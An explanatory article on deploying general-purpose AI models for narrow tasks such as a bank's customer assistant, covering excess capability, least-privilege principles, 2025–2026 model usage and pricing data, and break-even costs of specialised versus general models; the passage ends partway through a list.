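# Why general AI models are used for narrow tasks, and what that does to risk

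## What does it mean to give a narrow task to a general model?

A general-purpose AI model can do many different kinds of task without retraining for each one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the work of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly defines general-purpose AI as AI that "can perform a wide variety of tasks". Such models write software, translate, summarise contracts and discuss biology. Businesses also use them for work that needs little of this range, such as sorting invoices or telling customers when a branch opens. A deployed model's excess capability is whatever it can do beyond what its task needs.

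Suppose a bank wants an assistant on its website and in its app. Customers ask it about cards, fees and opening hours 2 million times a month. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in its own product or process. The provider is the organisation that makes the model or sells access to it.

### Four ways to fill the job

Ordinary code could do part of the work. A program could look for the word "open" and the name of a branch, then print the matching row from a table. It would never invent an opening time, but it would fail on "can I still get in after work on Thursday?" unless a programmer had anticipated that wording.

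A specialised model, which has been trained for one task or a few closely related ones, copes better with wording. The simplest kind sorts each message under one of, say, eighty labels ("lost card", "foreign transaction fee"), and code then returns the answer that bank staff wrote for that label. A more complex kind writes its own replies. To build one, the bank would probably start with an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download, run and alter. It would then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task, here old customer questions with good answers. If good answers are scarce, the bank can have a large model write them and train the smaller one to imitate them, which is called distillation.

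Models of this kind can be tiny. *ZeroHero* (2026) describes language agents with fewer than 10 million parameters that learned from the demonstrations of models with up to 30 billion. They solved multi-step tasks that required understanding and writing text, and in some cases they succeeded more often than the models they had learned from. The tests covered three environments, all of which were probably more orderly than dealing with a bank's customers.

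The bank could instead rent a general-purpose model. The most capable of these at a given time are called frontier models. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for running language models, puts their size at hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters. The same companies often also sell small general models, which are cheaper and less capable but can still do many kinds of task.

With either, the bank sends each customer's message through an API, the interface by which a deployer passes requests to a provider's model. It pays per token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. With every message, the bank also sends a system prompt, a set of standing instructions telling the model to act as the bank's assistant, answer questions about cards, fees and opening hours, and decline everything else. An employee can draft the prompt in an afternoon, with no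 training data or machine-learning staff. The bank pays for the prompt's tokens each time it is sent, which is 2 million times a month.

The system prompt doesn't remove any of the frontier model's abilities. If a customer asks for a Python script, the request is out of scope, meaning that the bank did not intend the model to serve it. The model could still write the script, and if the script is harmless, the instruction to decline is probably all that stops it. The label-sorting model would file the same message under "other" because it can only assign labels.

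### General, capable, permitted

People often confuse an assistant's generality, capability and permissions. Generality is the range of tasks it can take on. Capability is how well it does them and how hard they can get before it fails. Permissions are the data it may read, the tools it may run and the accounts it may change.

A chess engine is extremely capable but not general at all. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) presents an open model with 3 billion parameters that is general by ordinary standards, since it reasons, writes code and carries out long searches, but it is not a frontier model. Its search performance still approaches that of general models with more than 100 billion parameters. The word "small" describes a model's size and price, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and it is becoming less reliable each year.

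Generality and capability tend to rise together, which matters when choosing between a large general model and a small specialised one. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Belcak and colleagues, presents the counterargument that large models have beaten small ones of the same generation even on specialised language tasks, including small models that developers trained for exactly those tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that developers can break the work into steps so simple that broad understanding adds little. For the bank, that reply is convincing when a customer asks what a replacement card costs, but weaker when a customer describes three overlapping charges and asks which one is the mistake.

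Permission is separate from both. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read a file as opposed to permission to write to it. A frontier model that can see only the bank's public fee schedule cannot move any money, while forty lines of ordinary code with write access to the card system could block every card the bank has issued. But tight permissions don't make the frontier model less capable. It can still write anything it is able to write in the chat window, which is the one thing the bank has to let it use.

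The word "capability" adds to the confusion because it can also mean a kind of permission. Saltzer and Schroeder used it for an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may open a given object. Some recent work on AI agents (models that act through software tools) uses it in a similar sense. For example, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes limiting which tools an agent can see, without changing the model's own abilities. Official guidance is also mostly about permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts least privilege first among its ten principles for managing agents. A January draft outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) asks organisations to identify the minimum access rights that users, services, models and pipelines need. A bank could follow that advice fully and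 still run the most capable model on the market. The outline covers only predictive AI, the kind that forecasts failures or screens job applicants. Assistants built on language models are a proposed use case of the same project, called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since October 2026.

An AI system's permissions can still grow with its capability. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) builds an economic model with separate terms for how capable an AI system is and how much authority it exposes. When a firm's governance lags, a more capable system can end up with more authority. The security burden may then grow faster than the productivity gain, reducing how much of the system the firm can profitably deploy. If governance keeps authority from rising with capability, more capable systems support wider deployment again. The analysis is theoretical and leaves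 out strategic attackers and competition between firms. At the bank, for example, if the assistant handles fee questions well, somebody will propose letting it refund fees.

### From least privilege to least capability

Least-capability deployment means using the least capable model, or model setting, that does the task to the required standard. The idea comes from a group of older rules, each of which limits something else.

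Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege limits what programs and users can access, not how capable they are. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main benefits are that an accident or error does less damage and that investigators have fewer programs to check when somebody misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder give the military "need-to-know" rule as an example. Earlier in the paper, they use an airline to show why different users of one system need different authority. A reservation agent can book and cancel for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

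*The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), a finding for the World Wide Web Consortium, limits the tool itself by advising publishers to pick the least powerful computer language that suits the purpose. In a fully general programming language, one typically cannot tell what a program will do without running it. If a weather service publishes its readings as structured data, any other program can tabulate or average them, but if the readings are inside a Java applet, a search engine cannot even detect that they concern the weather. The main aim was to make information reusable, though the paper adds that weaker languages are usually easier to secure. It also warns against choosing a language that is too limited, because the clumsy patches needed to work around it create a mess of their own. A bank that compensates for a weak model with hundreds of special rules would have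 the same problem.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems, includes a control called "least functionality" that limits a system's functions. Its core instruction, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CM-7 Least Functionality*, is to configure a system to provide only "mission essential capabilities". To comply, an organisation removes software it does not use, closes idle network ports and, where feasible, gives each component a single function. A stricter version allows only programs on an approved list to run. Of the older rules, this one is closest to the bank's problem because it treats an unused function as a risk even when nobody has abused it.

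Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), extended the idea from what a system may touch to how it thinks. Arbital's *Minimality principle* concerns the first artificial general intelligence, a setting in which each extra bit of power adds danger. Its builders should choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the system, even if another plan has fewer risky-looking actions. Routine operations might search for strategies within a single field, for instance, while searches across every field would be rare, visible to the programmers and subject to their approval. A bank's customer service assistant is a far less dramatic case, but its builders can also ask what kinds of thinking the job requires.

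The Delegation Risk Framework applies that step to everyday software. In the framework's *The Family of "Least X" Principles*, "least intelligence" means that each component gets the minimum cognitive capability its task needs. Least privilege and least scope are separate entries on the same list, so a component that writes code can rate high on intelligence and low on privilege. Under "least generality", the designer ranks the ways to build a component, from hard-coded rules through narrow fine-tuned models to general models, and uses the first that works. The framework's *5-Minute Introduction* applies this to a chat bot that answers questions from company documents, similar to the bank's assistant. Code finds the relevant document, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters writes the answer, and more code posts it at a limited rate.

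The framework is a sketch. According to Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site*, Ozzie Gooen wrote it in a few days with substantial help from the AI model Claude, and nobody has validated its recommendations in working systems. Its terms are also inconsistent. Its *Core Concepts* page has "least capability" where the longer list has "least intelligence", and defines it as the minimum ability to take actions, which is closer to permission. The framework is useful because it states the rule plainly, but it offers no evidence that the rule works.

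### Why "least" is hard to define for a model

An administrator can list everything a clerk's login allows, remove permission to open a file and check that the file no longer opens. Least functionality relies on the same kind of list, and NIST's catalogue has a companion control that requires an inventory of system components, down to software version numbers. A model comes with no such inventory. It consists of billions of numbers, with no entry marked "Python" or "chemistry" for the bank to delete. Its abilities also overlap. To understand an angry, misspelt complaint about an overdraft fee, a model uses much the same skill it would use on any other English text. *No More, No Less* (2026), which tries to build adjustable privilege into language models, starts from the question of what "access" could mean inside one.

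Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted access decisions to rest on "permission rather than exclusion", which means starting from no access and adding what the job requires. A mistake in such a system usually causes a refusal, and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a system that starts open and lists exceptions lets the wrong thing through and may go unnoticed. The bank gives up this protection by using a general-purpose model, which starts open. Even a system prompt that names three permitted subjects and forbids the rest only adds an instruction, and the model keeps all its abilities.

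There may also be no single least capable model that can do the task. Suppose two models each answer 97% of the bank's test questions correctly. One writes decent code but knows no Spanish, while the other is fluent in Spanish but very bad at coding. Neither is less capable overall, so the bank has to decide which extra ability worries it more. The choice also depends on the required standard, since a bank that insists on 99% may have to rule out both.

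The bank can collect 1,000 real questions and test the options on them in order of price, starting with the cheapest and stopping at the first that reaches the standard. If a model gets 970 right, its true rate is probably within about one percentage point of 97%. At 97%, it would still give some 60,000 wrong answers a month. The test settles whether a model is good enough, but the bank learns very little about what else the model can do, because nobody can draw a random sample of 1,000 from everything a customer might get it to attempt.

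## Which models do deployers actually use?

Usage data show that deployers mostly buy general-purpose models, even for simple jobs, and that few train their own. The models they buy are often much less capable than the best on sale, and in 2026 large bills pushed many deployers towards cheaper ones.

### Where the data come from

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of records. The first comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single API. The researchers collected prices and daily token counts for each model from its live and archived public pages, and analysed usage from January to early December 2025. The second shows how many tokens each business customer of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, used on each model from July 2023 to June 2025. The researchers ranked models by the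 Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from eight benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and coding. Only about half of the models on OpenRouter had a score, but those models handled 87% of the tokens.

Neither source is a representative sample of businesses. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and nearly half of their tokens are used for programming. Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu estimate in *AI Premium* that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's monthly AI tokens. Azure's customers are probably more like a bank, but OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so those customers had little choice. Neither source includes models that companies run on their own machines. Three of the four authors also held positions at Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

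In 2026 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a later version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also titled *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. This version uses only OpenRouter data. The findings about individual firms are based on the Azure records, so they come only from the 2025 working paper.

### Falling prices, rising ability

The price of a given level of ability has fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model at each level of the index. For ability on a par with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, the price per token fell about a thousandfold in two years.

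Yet the average price customers paid hardly changed during 2025. It stayed near $1 per million tokens for the text they sent to models and moved between about $2 and $4 for the text they got back. Customers kept moving to better models. In January, half of all tokens went to models scoring 0.30 or more on the index, and by December that midpoint had risen to 0.44. The blogger asator, in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes the journal version's statement that firms are "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall".

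Deployers may upgrade to a new model for reasons that have little to do with the task. New closed models, whose parameters the provider does not release, tend to cost about as much as the ones they replace. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models barely changed. A bank that made the same switch would have given its assistant more coding and reasoning ability at the same price per token, even if its customers' questions had not got harder.

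### How far below the frontier

Most customers still did not use the best model available. In December 2025, nine in ten tokens on OpenRouter went to models scoring about 0.6 or less, while the best model scored above 0.7. Demirer and colleagues found the same broad pattern on Azure. Their figures for late 2025 give a rough ranking of models, with GPT-4 added for comparison.

| Model or type of use | Intelligence Index |
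| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.24 |
| Translation, average | 0.32 |
| Trivia, average | 0.37 |
| Median token, all uses | 0.44 |
| Science, average | 0.47 |
| Programming, average | 0.51 |
| 90th-percentile token, all uses | about 0.6 |
| Best available model | above 0.7 |

Programming had the highest average of the twelve categories, at 0.51. Demirer and colleagues describe it as relying on models "close to the frontier", which is fair compared with translation, but its average is still well below 0.7. Differences on the index are also hard to compare, since a step from 0.3 to 0.4 need not be as large or as useful as one from 0.6 to 0.7.

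The prices customers paid didn't closely follow task difficulty. They paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work, even though legal users were among the quickest to take up new models. None of the twelve categories is customer service, so a bank can't look up the figure for that use.

A model below the frontier can also have much more ability than its task needs. GPT-4 led the index for about a year with a score of 0.24, and by late 2025 even the average translation job went to a model that scored higher. A model's distance from the frontier only measures how much ability the deployer turned down, not how much excess capability the chosen model has.

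*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams that had deployed AI agents, 17 of which used closed models. Ten teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, then state-of-the-art models. Engineers typically tried the most powerful models they could get and chose among them based on results, rather than starting with the cheapest and working up.

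Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Pan and colleagues count each team once, however many requests it sends. Token counts give most weight to the heaviest users, who have the most reason to economise. The teams' jobs were also harder than answering simple customer questions. One team's agents helped clinicians obtain insurers' approval, and another's helped engineers resolve software incidents. The researchers also found their first teams through their own contacts at large technology companies. Frontier models may well account for a larger share of deployments than of tokens, but 20 teams are too few to show how much larger.

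### One model or several

If a company uses one model for everything, it needs one that can do its hardest task, so the model will be more capable than its easier tasks require. For example, a bank that needs a strong model to review loan contracts may use the same model to tell customers its opening hours.

Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms on Azure used a single model in any given month. The share using several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. One model still accounted for over 90% of usage at most of these multi-model firms, although a substantial share used a second model for at least 15%. The researchers conclude that most firms were trying models out rather than assigning different models to different tasks. Some firms may also have been buying Claude or Gemini elsewhere, which the Azure records wouldn't show.

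By contrast, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. This is to be expected, because OpenRouter sells access to many models and some apps let their own users choose. Half of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also combined models. In their wider survey the figure was 59%, but it covers only 22 deployed systems.

By 2026, companies were paying more AI vendors. DualEntry's *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers* reports that in the company's own sample of AI buyers, the share paying just one AI vendor fell from 50% in March 2024 to 20.8% in March 2026, when 54.2% paid six or more. Those vendors include makers of coding tools and search products, so a company could pay six of them and still run its customer assistant on one frontier model.

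### The swing to open-weight models

Most customers in 2025 did not choose open-weight models, even though they were cheaper. Demirer and colleagues compared prices while holding constant the index score, the amount of text a model can take in and several other features. The natural logarithm of the price was about 2.0 lower for open-weight models, which means they cost about 14% (e⁻²) as much as comparable closed models. That is a saving of about 86%, which the researchers round to 90% in their summary.

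*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put the open-weight share of tokens at about a third in late 2025. More than half of those open-weight tokens went on roleplay, such as interactive stories and games. Another study's introduction puts the open-weight share below 30% throughout, but its chart shows a rise from about 25% in January to 45% in August and a fall back to 25% by December.

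OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), again a vendor's account of its own platform, reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. If they had 22% of the tokens and about 74% of the spending, a closed-model token cost on average roughly ten times as much as an open-weight one.

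The open-weight models at the top of OpenRouter's rankings are general models, much like the closed ones they displaced, and can write software and hold a conversation. A bank that switches to one through an API pays less, but its assistant is no narrower than before.

Much of the swing also came from agents, which work differently from a bank's assistant. An agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier results at each step. In October 2026, the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for customers whose usage looked human. By November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but 21% of requests. The token share could therefore flip even if most short requests kept going to the same models.

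The average price per token didn't stay flat after 2025 either. On OpenRouter, it fell by 84% from early January to late November 2026, as paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold. The comparison with 2025 is rough, because Demirer and colleagues couldn't see discounts for cached text, which a provider has already processed and charges less to read again. On OpenRouter in 2026, fresh input cost nearly eight times as much as cached input, so some of the 84% fall probably comes from agents rereading the same material.

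### Turnover and concentration

The leading models change quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 processed about 60% of tokens. The same ten processed about 30% in September, and none of them had been released as of February.

Within one type of work, though, a single model can dominate. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, adds up the squares of the percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Translation averaged close to 8,000 during 2025, about the score if one model did 89% of the work and another did 11%. Programming, health and marketing fell between 3,000 and 5,000. Customers with undemanding tasks have evidently not spread out across dozens of small models.

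By late 2026, one cheap model handled a large share of all tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article for the Chinese state outlet China.org.cn, gives OpenRouter's figures for 16 to 22 November. A version of V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, handled about 65 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 31%. An earlier version came second, followed by Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash and Tencent's Hy4 Flash. Several companies use the name "Flash" for the faster, cheaper members of a model family. Only six weeks earlier, models from Xiaomi and StepFun had been third and fourth, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026).

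The ranking by spending is different. More money on OpenRouter goes to implementing software than to any other kind of task, and 陈 reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that money. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

### Routing

High bills seem to have caused the shift in 2026. The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest* (2026) describes enterprise bills that tripled even as token prices collapsed, because agents use many more tokens per task. According to the article, buyers now look for the cheapest model that is good enough. This is close to least-capability deployment, but these buyers want to save money and would be just as happy with a very capable model if it were cheap. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that such cost-cutting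 could slow the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Deployers can cut costs with model routing, in which software sends each request to one of several models, usually the cheapest one predicted to handle it adequately. 潘, in *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, summarises mid-2026 reporting by the technology news site The Information that OpenRouter's automatic router chose Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheap Google model, about a third of the time and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 only about 10% of the time. Customers set their own balance between cost and quality, so these shares partly reflect how much they wanted to save.

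Vendors or their customers reported the savings that 潘 lists. Palantir, which sells a routing tool, cites one case in which switching from GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano cut computing costs by 97%. The builder McCarthy used 60% fewer tokens with Palantir's tool than a year before, but the tool also rewrites prompts and blocks duplicate requests, so the drop can't all be attributed to routing. The share of business requests that pass through a router remains unclear.

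Deployers who route tasks between models also keep using the frontier model. 凤凰网科技's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that the legal AI company Harvey gives routine work to GLM-5.2, a cheaper Chinese model. If GLM-5.2 classifies a task as too hard, it calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The frontier model handles fewer requests, but any request that looks difficult enough can still reach it.

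### Fine-tuned models

Specialised models are harder to count. The Next Web cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the share of business applications with a built-in "task-specific" AI agent would rise from less than 5% in late 2025 to 40% in late 2026. The forecast covers agents rather than specialised models, and an agent with a single task can still run on a frontier general model, as the bank's assistant would if the bank rented one and gave it a strict system prompt.

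The best direct count covers only 20 teams and is already a year old. Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams between April and November 2025. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models, and six used models with further training. Five of those six had fine-tuned models on examples, and three of those five did so only for certain clients. Four of the five also used an off-the-shelf model in the same system.

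Fine-tuning has since become cheaper and more common, though from a low base. Forrester, a technology advisory firm, points to new models from Thomson Reuters for law and tax, from the insurer Travelers for underwriting, and from Harvey itself. But it still calls the pace of development and release "a relative trickle across most enterprises".

Salesforce's *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models* describes one such change in detail. The company sells AI customer service agents, which once ran entirely on a single rented model. It has since fine-tuned open-weight models for separate steps, including one that sorts requests using up to 200 labels and another that checks whether the final answer is sound. The sorting model has 20 billion parameters and answers in about 26 milliseconds, compared with 1,446 for a frontier model. Salesforce reported these figures itself, and it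 still uses a frontier model for the main reasoning.

Usage statistics probably miss many specialised models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share on OpenRouter during 2025. But they warn that companies often run models of that size on their own machines, so total use may have grown. For example, if a bank sorted its 2 million monthly messages with a small model on its own server, no marketplace would record that use.

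## When is a specialised model cheaper than a general one?

A general model rented through an API costs little to set up, and the deployer then pays for each request. A specialised model costs a lot up front, but each request may then be cheaper. It therefore pays off only above a certain number of requests a month, the break-even volume. On plausible figures, the bank's assistant, with 2 million requests a month, falls short of that volume, and a small general model is cheaper than both other options.

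### What goes into each bill

An API bill can have four parts. The provider charges for input tokens, which cover the system prompt, the customer's message and any attached documents. It charges more for output tokens, which make up the model's reply. Many models also produce reasoning tokens before they reply, which providers bill as output even if the customer never sees them. Cached tokens, such as those in a system prompt that opens every request, cost a fraction of the input price. OpenAI multiplies each token count by its rate and adds the results.

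With a specialised model, the bank spends most of the money before launch. It has to collect old customer questions, strip out names and account numbers, and pay people to label the questions or write good answers. It then trains a model, usually more than once, and tests it. After launch, the bank needs a machine to run the model and somebody to fix failures and retrain it when the fees change.

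A provider can take over some of the work of fine-tuning a model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the deployer cleans its data, uploads it and pays a fine-tuning fee that typically depends on the amount of data. The deployer then pays by use, as it would for any other model.

### The break-even formula

If the bank sends V requests a month, the general model costs c_g × V. The specialised model costs F/T + M + H + c_s × V. The two are equal at the break-even volume:

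V\* = (F/T + M + H) / (c_g − c_s)

- F is the one-off cost of data, training and evaluation.
- T is the number of months the model stays in service.
- M is monthly upkeep, which is mostly staff.
- H is monthly hosting.
- c_g and c_s are the costs per request of the general and the specialised model.

Writing and testing a prompt for the general model also costs money, so F and M should include only the specialised model's additional costs.

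Suppose, for illustration, that F is $120,000, T is 12 months, M is $15,000 (perhaps one engineer) and H is $5,000. A request costs 1 cent with a frontier model and 0.1 cents with the specialised one. The specialised model's fixed costs are $10,000 + $15,000 + $5,000 = $30,000 a month, and it saves 0.9 cents per request, so it breaks even at about 3.33 million requests a month ($30,000 ÷ $0.009). At 2 million requests a month, the frontier model is cheaper, costing $20,000 compared with $32,000 for the specialised one.

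| Assumption changed | Break-even volume | Frontier model at 2 million | Specialised model at 2 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.33 million | $20,000 | $32,000 |
| c_g falls to $0.003 | 15 million | $6,000 | $32,000 |
| T halves to 6 months | 4.44 million | $20,000 | $42,000 |
| M falls to $3,000 | 2 million | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| c_g rises to $0.03 | 1.03 million | $60,000 | $32,000 |

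The result is most sensitive to c_g. If c_g drops to 0.3 cents, which is plausible after the price falls of 2025 and 2026, the specialised model saves only 0.2 cents per request and the break-even volume rises to 15 million. But at a frontier price of $40 per million output tokens, 500 reasoning tokens add 2 cents to a request, which makes the specialised model clearly cheaper. A charge for the risk of excess capability would also favour the specialised model.

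Halving the service life, T, adds $10,000 a month, and T may well be short because better general models keep arriving. Even if the bank got a finished specialised model for free, making F zero, upkeep and hosting would still cost $20,000 a month, more than the $18,000 the model would save at this volume. The largest cost is the engineer. If the bank already had a team looking after several models, and this one took only a fifth of one person's time, it would break even at 2 million requests.

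A small general model priced at 0.1 cents a request, with no fixed cost, would cost $2,000 a month. Since c_g now equals c_s, the denominator of the fraction is zero, and no volume is large enough to make the specialised model as cheap.

The small general model has to be accurate enough. Suppose it answers 97% of questions correctly and the specialised model answers 99%. The specialised model then avoids 40,000 wrong answers a month for an extra $30,000, or 75 cents each. That could be worth paying if a wrong answer often leads to a phone call. But if the frontier model also reached 99%, it would avoid the same errors for 45 cents each.

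### Late-2026 prices

For comparison with the assumed prices, the real prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model. A request with 5,000 tokens of cached standing text (instructions, fee schedule, branch hours), 300 tokens of new text, a 150-token reply and no reasoning would cost 0.94 cents: 0.10 cents for the standing text, 0.24 cents for the new text and 0.60 cents for the reply. The reply is less than 3% of the tokens but nearly two-thirds of the cost.

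The same calculation works for the models in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, another price list from November 2026.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per request | Cost of 2 million requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 1.04 cents | $20,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 0.94 cents | $18,800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 0.52 cents | $10,400 |
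| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.26 cents | $5,200 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | 0.13 cents | $2,600 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.016 cents | $310 |

One cent is therefore a fair figure for a frontier model. A tenth of a cent is close to the price of Terra but about six times the price of the cheapest models, so the specialised model compares less favourably with those than in the example. Anthropic recommends Haiku for simple tasks.

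*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years up to March 2026, while flagship prices followed no steady trend.

Without caching, the same request to Fable 5.2 would cost 4.8 cents and the bank would pay about $97,000 a month, which would make the specialised model cheaper. Writing to the cache costs more than ordinary input, but even a fresh write every five minutes would add only about $440 a month.

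The longer a task's replies, the more it favours a specialised model. According to *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), a typical agent request uses about 1,050 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens. At Fable's prices that would cost 5.6 cents, six times as much as a question to the bank. Work that can wait favours the general model, because both companies sell slower processing at a discount. Anthropic's discount is 50%, so a company that sorts its invoices overnight could halve c_g.

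The assumed c_s of 0.1 cents is also reasonable. OpenAI charges existing customers $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. The bank's request would cost 0.07 cents if training had made the standing text unnecessary, and 0.17 cents if the bank still had to send it. Training the model on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, used three times over, would cost only $150 at $5 per million tokens.

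However, a bank starting now couldn't buy this service, because OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users. Existing fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the models they are based on. The fine-tuned model's tokens are also expensive by late-2026 standards. OpenAI charges an eighth as much for input to GPT-6 Luna, which the deployer doesn't have to train.

### Labels cost more than training

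Computing time is a minor part of F when the model is small. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists who need to classify text, puts the cost of fine-tuning a small model called Confli-mBERT at $5 to $15. That model outperformed every commercial API in the comparison. The guide also notes that researchers rarely run an API over their data just once, because they test and revise their prompts. This can raise the bill to between five and twenty times the cost of a single pass.

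*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) gives an even smaller total, about $6, for a model that extracts facts from radiology reports. GPT-4o labelled 2,000 reports for $4.88, and fine-tuning an open-weight model on them cost $1.17. With that one-off cost spread over three years, the fine-tuned model becomes cheaper than sending every report to GPT-4o at about 900 reports a year. The $6 excludes staff costs and covers only one training run. Including all twenty runs in the experiment raises the total to $72 and the break-even volume to 10,500 reports a year.

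Paying people to label training data makes a specialised model much more expensive. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), Walmart researchers trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, to sort free-text survey responses into 16 topics and compared it with prompting GPT-3.5. The classifier cost about $11,000, nearly all of it for labelling 21,000 training responses, estimated at 2023 rates. Classifying the 10,000 test responses with GPT-3.5 cost $16. At that rate, the classifier would become cheaper only after about 7 million responses.

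GPT-3.5 was cheaper but performed much worse. It scored 79 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned topics, while RoBERTa scored 96. If Walmart needed a score above 90, its GPT-3.5 prompts were not good enough, however little they cost. A late-2026 model would probably narrow the gap, but the comparison doesn't include one.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares a small local model, Laya, with Jev, a closed model priced per decision. Its rule is that fine-tuning Laya makes sense only if there are enough labels to bring it within two percentage points of Jev's accuracy and the labels cost less than the API charges they replace. Reaching that accuracy took 4,000 labels. At an assumed $1 per label, the bank would recover the money after 400,000 requests at the frontier price of 1 cent each, but only after about 26 million at Haiku's price.

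Failed attempts add to F as well. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developing a frontier model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing in total as the final training run. In the radiology study, the full set of experiments cost twelve times as much as the $6 version that went into use, which is still only about $72. The guide also includes the cost of migrating to another model later, which the formula leaves out unless the deployer adds it to F.

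### The case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* makes the economic argument for replacing large models. Citing earlier publications, Belcak and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, report that serving a model with 7 billion parameters involves 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and arithmetic than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model takes only a few hours on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models.

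A specialised model is cheaper when it is smaller, and a deployer can get the same saving by renting a small general model. In November 2026, Anthropic charged 80 times as much per token for Fable 5.2 as for Haiku 5.5. The number of parameters is a weaker guide to cost than it used to be, because many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured a model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. On a fully loaded GPU with compressed parameters, it cost $0.21 per million output tokens, against $0.24 for an 8-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token.

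Belcak and colleagues estimated what share of the large-model calls in three open-source agent systems a specialised small model could handle reliably. Their estimates were about 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with roles such as product manager and engineer; 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% for Cradle, which operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking. They based these estimates on what each system does and did not test them by swapping the models. They judged that a small model could handle routine code and fixed formats, but mostly not planning or unexpected errors.

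The paper also gives a six-step procedure for converting an agent:

1. Log the agent's model calls, apart from those that talk directly to people, in encrypted and anonymised form.
2. Gather 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove sensitive data.
3. Group similar calls to find recurring tasks, such as recognising what a user wants.
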